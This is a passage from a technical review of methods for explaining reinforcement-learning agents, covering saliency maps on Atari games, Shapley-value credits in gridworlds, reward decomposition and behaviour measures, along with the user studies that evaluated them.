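Beylier and colleagues combined maps with tests of behaviour on a larger scale. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on four Atari games and measured the share of each agent's relevance that fell on each type of object. Two of the algorithms, A2C and PPO, are actor-critic methods. The other two are the deep Q-network (DQN) and QR-DQN, which estimates 50 points of the distribution of returns for each action.

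In Breakout, the DQN and QR-DQN agents ended training with about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. This gap could reflect a difference between the agents or a difference in which outputs their maps explain.

For DQN, the relevance starts from the whole list of Q-values. In the Breakout frame used earlier, with Q-values of 3.4, 3.1, 3.1 and 2.8, "left" would supply 27% of the starting relevance and "right" 23%, so the result is close to an explanation of the average Q-value. For QR-DQN, the list contains the points of every action's distribution. For A2C and PPO, the relevance starts from the output of the policy network. The paper says these networks combine a policy output and a value output, but it doesn't make clear whether the value output contributes to the maps.

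The targets alone could therefore produce some of the difference. Greydanus and colleagues found that, in a single Breakout agent, the critic's map highlighted the bricks and the actor's map highlighted the ball and paddle. A profile of Q-values should resemble the critic's map, and a profile of logits should resemble the actor's.

But the tests of behaviour suggest that the agents differ as well. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display or the colour of the wall had no measurable effect on any of the four agents. The bricks must have affected the choice of action as well as the values, because recolouring them would have left the greedy action unchanged if they had raised or lowered all the Q-values equally.

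Another experiment varied the size of the buffer in which DQN stores past experience to learn from repeatedly, while keeping the algorithm, and so the type of target, the same. A larger buffer raised the share of relevance on the bricks from about 25% to about 60%, and agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN. These results come from only three agents per setting, but a difference in targets can't explain them.

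Beylier and colleagues also repeated the Breakout comparison with two gradient methods and a perturbation method. For these methods, they used the activity of the last hidden layer as the target in all four algorithms, which makes the comparison fairer because the targets are of the same kind. For the perturbation method, they used the score of Greydanus and colleagues but replaced the logits with this layer's activity. DQN and QR-DQN again relied heavily on the bricks.

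A drawback of such a map is that it doesn't depend on the output layer. Randomising that layer would leave the map unchanged, so it necessarily fails the first step of the sanity check. In A2C and PPO, the actor and critic also share this hidden layer, so the map can't separate what affects the policy from what affects the value. Beylier and colleagues didn't compare maps of an action, an advantage and a state value, so the figures of 60% and 20% may well depend on the target, even though the contrast in behaviour does not.

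Their custom version of Pong gives cleaner evidence because every agent uses A2C. Some agents earned reward only for playing the first of two balls, while others also earned reward for hitting the second. The saliency maps placed more relevance on the first ball for the first group and on the second ball for the second group. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one ball, agents usually went for the one with more relevance, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours.

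Other recent work maps different outputs separately. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) draws one gradient map for the state value and another for the log-probability of an action, and measures what share of each map is nearly dark. *TDHook* (2025) draws one map for the logit of the best legal move in a chess position and another for the probability of winning. These maps have clearly defined targets, but the share of dark pixels measures only how concentrated a map is, not whether its bright pixels matter.

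### What people can read from a map

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) asked 100 people to identify agents' goals from explanations of the agents' decisions, including maps that explain an action rather than a goal. The agents were deep Q-networks, each trained to pursue one of four goals in Ms. Pac-Man: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible.

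With SARFA maps, people chose correctly 22.5% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, a gap small enough to be chance with 400 answers. A written description of the agent's next action did little better, at 28.7%. Videos of how the agent had behaved in similar situations during training raised the figure to 53.0%.

When people used the maps to identify an agent's goal, their most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, they most often thought that agents trained to lose a life were trained to eat dots. A map can correctly highlight a ghost that affects the agent's next move without showing whether the agent was trained to avoid the ghost or run into it.

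This result shows that a map of one action can be a poor guide to the agent's goal. It isn't evidence that SARFA misrepresents the action it explains, because Towers and colleagues didn't test that. They also didn't try a map of the state value, which would have been a useful comparison.

### A game machine with known workings

None of these tests can compare a map with a known correct one. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rewrote the Atari console as two differentiable programs that could help with this. They checked that both programs exactly reproduce an existing emulator's memory and screen in 64 games. Because the console's workings are known, researchers can compare a map with the real cause of what appears on the screen.

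Maier and colleagues first demonstrated their method on the cannon in Space Invaders. Pushing the joystick right moves the cannon, but an ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero everywhere, because the cannon's position is a whole number that jumps from one column to the next. The index of a greedy action has the same problem. When they replaced the jump with a smooth approximation in the gradient calculation, the gradient for "right" fell entirely on the cannon.

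The zero gradient was mathematically correct but misrepresented what the joystick does. A test of the arithmetic alone would not have caught this.

The console's known workings cover how joystick input produces the screen, whereas a saliency map of an agent concerns how the agent gets from the screen to an action. Maier and colleagues haven't yet tested a trained agent or ranked any saliency methods. One could extend their approach by pairing the console with a simple hand-written player whose rules are also known, then checking separately whether maps of its values and maps of its choices highlight the right parts of the screen.

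## What explaining one action leaves out: performance and later rewards

A saliency map can be faithful to the greedy action's value, or to the gap between that value and another action's, without showing whether the action helped the agent. A Q-value is the network's prediction of future return, so its map is the same whether or not the agent goes on to receive that return. The Q-value also combines rewards expected at different times into one number. In Breakout, a Q-value of 3.4 might come from bricks the ball is about to hit or from bricks it will hit much later.

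Suppose a self-driving car reaches a junction where a road sign points right, and the routes to the left and right are equally long. The sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect how far it travels. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) uses a similar junction to argue that researchers had overlooked the agent's performance, an important target for explanation.

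### Behaviour, predictions and outcomes

Most earlier work on agents had computed Shapley values, the averaged credits that SILVER also uses, for the policy or the value function, with a software package called SHAP. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, define three targets side by side:

- *Behaviour* is the probability that the agent takes a given action.
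- *Prediction* is the estimate of the return, such as the network's state value.
- *Outcome* is the return the agent obtains on average when it plays on from the state.

Each definition has to specify what happens when the agent doesn't know some of the features. Let $C$ be the set of features it knows and $s_C$ their values in state $s$. For behaviour and predictions, Beechey and colleagues average over all the states that share those values, weighting each state by how often the agent visits it:

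$$\pi_C(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid S) \,\big|\, S_C = s_C\big], \qquad V_C = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(S) \,\big|\, S_C = s_C\big]$$

$G_C$ measures the outcome. It is the agent's average return when it acts on the probabilities $\pi_C$ whenever it is in state $s$ and follows its normal policy everywhere else.

With two features, $x$ and $y$, and any of the three quantities as $f$, the credit for $x$ is

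$$\phi_x = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(f_{\{x\}} - f_{\varnothing}\big) + \big(f_{\{x,y\}} - f_{\{y\}}\big)\Big]$$

### A gridworld with five states

In one of their examples, an agent walks across a small grid and observes two features, its $x$- and $y$-coordinates. State 1 is at the bottom left, with state 2 to its right. States 3 and 4 lie above state 2, on the way to the goal. The agent loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for reaching the goal. It starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and its policy is to go east from state 1 and north from everywhere else. It never visits the fifth state, so that state has no effect on the averages.

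The agent passes through states 2, 3 and 4 in every episode but through state 1 in only half of them, so the weights are 1/7 for state 1 and 2/7 for each of the others. Suppose it is in state 1 and knows neither coordinate. It goes east with probability 1/7 and otherwise walks north into a wall. On average it needs seven attempts to get to state 2, from which it earns 7 points, so its return is −7 + 7 = 0. The table gives the same calculation for each set of known features, taking the value estimate to be accurate:

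| What the agent knows in state 1 | Probability of east | Return obtained | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.14 | 0 | 7.71 |
| Only $x$ | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Only $y$ | 0.33 | 4 | 6.67 |
| Both | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| **Credit for $x$** | +0.76 | +4 | −1.19 |
| **Credit for $y$** | +0.10 | +2 | −0.52 |

The credits for the value estimate are negative because state 1 is the farthest from the goal, so learning that the agent is there lowers the estimate. Both coordinates still help the agent choose the right action and earn more. The negative credits don't mean that the coordinates count against going east, or that the agent would do better without them.

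In this example, the credits for the action and the return have the same signs but different proportions. The $x$-coordinate gets eight times as much credit as $y$ for the action but only twice as much for the return. Knowing $y$ raises the probability of going east only from 1/7 to 1/3, but this increase cuts the average number of attempts from seven to three.

The value estimate leaves out all of this because it is always calculated as if the agent will follow its full policy. Hiding a feature therefore changes what an observer would predict but not how the agent plays. For example, another of the gridworlds has two columns, and the best move is always north. The Q-value of "north" is 8 in the bottom row and 9 in the row above. In the bottom row, the $y$-coordinate gets a credit of −0.5 for the Q-value of the greedy action, since knowing it lowers the forecast from an average of 8.5 to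 8. Its credits for behaviour and return are zero, because the agent goes north whichever features it knows.

A contrastive target doesn't entirely solve this problem. The lead of "north" over "east" is 1 in every state, so $y$ gets no credit for it. But the lead of "north" over "south" is 2 in the upper row and 1 in the lower row, because going south reduces the return more from the upper row. The $y$-coordinate therefore gets −0.5 for that lead too, although the agent would go north in either row.

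A feature can also affect the return but get no credit for the value estimate. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player facing another perfect player always draws, so the expected return is the same in every position and every square gets zero credit for the value estimate. But when the opponent has two marks in a row, an agent that can't see them may fail to block and lose, so those two squares get the most credit for the return.

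### How far to trust the credits

Credits for the return show whether knowing a feature helped the agent do better, which the greedy action's map can't show. But they depend heavily on what one assumes about an agent that is missing information. In the 2025 version of the junction example, the sign gives a direction and a distance, and the agent sees only two signs on its route, "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles". Either feature is enough to tell the signs apart. At the first junction, averaging over visited states gives direction and distance a credit of 0.25 each for the right turn. If the agent follows the arrow and ignores the distance, though, direction should get 0.5 and distance nothing, as Beechey and colleagues themselves calculate for such an agent.

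The averaging method therefore measures which information is associated with the choice, including information the network may never use. SHAP's usual alternative fills in hidden features independently of the known ones. It assigns zero attribution to a feature the policy ignores, but it can run the network on impossible states, such as "right, 2 miles".

It is also easy to explain incorrect results convincingly. In an example from the 2023 paper, a taxi has to fetch a passenger. The paper reported that the taxi's $x$-coordinate contributed less to performance than its $y$-coordinate, and explained this by the risk of trying to pick someone up in the wrong place. The 2025 paper reports that the two credits had been swapped by accident, so $x$ contributes more.

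### The cost of Shapley values

An exact explanation takes on the order of $2^n \times |S|$ calculations, where $n$ is the number of features and $|S|$ the number of states. The largest example in the 2025 paper is a 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper, with 16 features, 65,536 subsets of them and about 175,000 states. Dividing an Atari frame into just 49 regions would give more than 500 trillion subsets. Explaining outcomes takes even more computation, because the agent has to keep playing from the state with information missing. By contrast, a saliency map of a Q-value requires only the network and the frame.

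Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace most of this work with trained networks. Their method, FastSVERL, begins with a network $g$ that sees only a random subset of the features and tries to predict the agent's action probabilities. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\pi(a \mid s) - g(s_C, a)\big)^2\Big]$$

States that give $g$ the same input can have different action probabilities, so $g$'s best prediction is their average, which is $\pi_C(a)$. Another network then learns to output a credit for every feature at once. It is trained over many random subsets $C$ to make the credits of the features in $C$ add up to $\pi_C(a) - \pi_\varnothing(a)$. Explaining the return requires one more network, which estimates the return the agent would get for each combination of a state to explain and a set of known features.

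In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for every network. In a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training the two networks for behaviour took about 1.9 million updates, roughly the same as with 24 features. Nobody can compute the exact answers for a game that large, so this result shows that training converges, but not that the credits are right. Errors in $g$ also carry over into the credits.

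Beechey and Şimşek avoid using $g$ by replacing the average with the agent's action probability in a single random state that shares the known features. In the small game, this halved the training time and was as accurate as using exact averages. They haven't yet tried the method on image inputs or tested whether people understand the explanations. To apply it to Atari, one would first have to group pixels into objects and then learn which frames are likely given the objects that remain visible.

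### A map for each type of reward

A Q-value adds up everything the agent expects to gain and lose. If a game has several types of reward, designers can train a separate Q-function for each type $c$, and the agent acts on their sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Any $Q_c$ for the greedy action can then serve as the attribution target. Maps of these components show which kinds of reward or penalty an object affects, which the map of the total can hide. Suppose removing an enemy fort from the picture would lower both the points the agent expects from attacking and the damage it expects to suffer by 30. The total wouldn't change, so the fort would be dark on the greedy action's map, although it is important to both parts.

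*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested such maps in a simple strategy game. At each decision, the agent's tank had to attack an object in one of four quadrants. The agent had six types of reward, for damaging or destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities, and a separate network for each type. To make the maps, Anderson and colleagues changed one property of an object at a time, for example turning an enemy into a friend or altering its health by 30%, and measured the change in each $Q_c$. The interface also showed the $Q_c$ values as a bar chart for every action.

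They divided 124 people who had never studied AI into four groups, which saw the maps, the bars, both or neither. Everyone watched the same 14 decisions and then described how the agent worked. Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation described it significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, the bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012), while the evidence for an effect of the maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

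The bars also showed that the agent wrongly expected large penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it was attacking enemies. It had learned its values while still making random exploratory moves, some of which hit friends, and it kept expecting such accidents after the random moves stopped. All eight people who noticed this had seen the bars. The agent usually attacked enemies anyway, so its choices did not reveal the fault, and a correct explanation of why it preferred one target to another might not either.

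None of the explanations made people consistently better at predicting the agent's next move. At three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both kinds of explanation did worst and people who saw neither did best. Those who saw both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. This isn't surprising, since five kinds of map for each combination of six rewards and four actions could come to 120 maps per decision.

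The study doesn't show that splitting the maps helped, because no group saw ordinary maps of the total Q-value. Someone also has to divide the reward into meaningful types before training, because a finished network with one Q-value per action doesn't contain the separate parts.

### A map for each future step

The Q-value can also be divided by when the rewards will arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the Q-values are 3.26 for "up" and 3.52 for "down". The separate rewards behind them look very different:

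| Action | Now | +1 step | +2 steps | +3 steps | +4 steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes are worth 4 points before discounting. The drone chooses "down" because most of the coins come sooner on that route, but the two Q-values don't show this.

To get these numbers from an Atari agent, Towers and colleagues give the network $N + 1$ outputs per action. The first $N$ predict the reward at each of the next $N$ steps, and the last predicts all the reward after that. The outputs add up to the Q-value, so the agent picks its action as before. A saliency map can target any one of these outputs to show what the expected reward at that time depends on.

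With $N = 40$, they made Grad-CAM maps for a frame of Breakout. The map for the reward at step $t+1$ was brightest on the ball, while the map for step $t+40$ put more weight on the bricks than on the ball. This makes sense because the ball's position determines whether it is about to hit a brick, and the remaining bricks determine what it can hit later. A map of the whole Q-value would mix what matters for the next reward with what matters for later ones.

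The bright ball means something different on the $t+1$ map than on an actor's map. An actor needs the ball's position to decide where to move the paddle. Moving the paddle can hardly affect a reward one step away, so the ball on the $t+1$ map is more likely to be bright because it predicts the reward than because it guides the move. Towers and colleagues also rescaled each map separately, so a bright map could belong to a very small expected reward. In another Breakout frame, the agent expected a reward only about once every 15 steps, so maps for most of the steps in between would have little to explain. Printing the expected reward next to each map would help.

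Subtracting one action's expected rewards from another's shows when they differ. In a frame of Seaquest, the expected reward came slightly earlier for firing at once than for waiting, and after that the expected rewards for the two actions became similar again. This fits the tiny action gaps that Wang and colleagues measured in the same game.

Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents instead of starting from scratch, which took about seven hours on one graphics processor. The retrained agents scored about as well as the old ones and trained about 10% more slowly, at 248 steps per second instead of 274. But the maps explain the retrained network, which may not compute its Q-values in quite the same way as the original, even though the values were close. The evidence that the maps are useful comes from examples, not from a test with users.

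### Explaining a habit instead of a move

All the targets so far concern one state at a time, but some problems only appear over many states. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that plays the same song in response to 10% of requests. The song may be a reasonable choice each time, so a map of any one decision would show nothing odd. The operators want to know why the system plays it so often.

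Rachum and colleagues propose to explain a *behaviour measure* $m(\pi)$, which can be any function that turns a policy into a single number. Most of their examples average something over a fixed set of observations $D$:

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\big[\,g(\pi(\cdot \mid o))\,\big]$$

For tailgating, $D$ could contain scenes in which one car is close behind another, and $g$ could be the probability that the rear car doesn't slow down. A measure can also compare two actions in a single observation, which returns to the question of why the agent chose one action over a foil.

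They built a measure of dangerous driving from six scenes in a simulator. In each scene $o_j$, an agent had changed lanes or sped up, and had crashed two steps later. The measure is the average probability of repeating those actions:

$$m_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} \pi(a_j \mid o_j)$$

Calculating $m(\pi)$ doesn't require any driving, since the scenes are fixed and the policy only has to output its probabilities. Rachum and colleagues tracked the measure during training but haven't yet used any method to explain it. They describe how three existing methods could be adapted to do so. One is the Shapley values of Beechey and colleagues, with $m(\pi)$ in place of the return. Another would find the training data that strengthened the behaviour, and the third would find the smallest change to the policy that would weaken it.

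A gradient map of $m_c$ would add little by itself. The pixels of one scene affect only that scene's term in the sum, so the result would be six ordinary maps of single actions, each at a sixth of its brightness. Finding a pattern requires adding up the same feature's scores across scenes. That is easy in this simulator, where the input is a small table of the positions and speeds of nearby cars. In an Atari game, the ball moves between frames, so we would have to add up the scores by object, as Beylier and colleagues did.

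Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's Shapley credits for an action's probability average exactly zero over the states the agent normally visits. Suppose the music service's measure is the song's average probability over all its usual requests. Knowing the listener's age might raise the probability for some people and lower it for others, but the average stays at 10% whichever features are known. Every feature would therefore get zero credit. To learn anything from the credits, the operators would have to choose a narrower set of requests or compare two groups of listeners.

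The main drawback of a behaviour measure is therefore the work of choosing the observations. Rachum and colleagues point out that if a measure of overtaking uses only scenes where the next car is 20 metres ahead, it will miss a driver who pulls out at 10 metres. A policy may also act strangely in scenes it never reaches, which would distort the measure without affecting the policy's driving. Overtaking takes several actions in order, so a good measure has to combine scenes from before, during and after the lane change.
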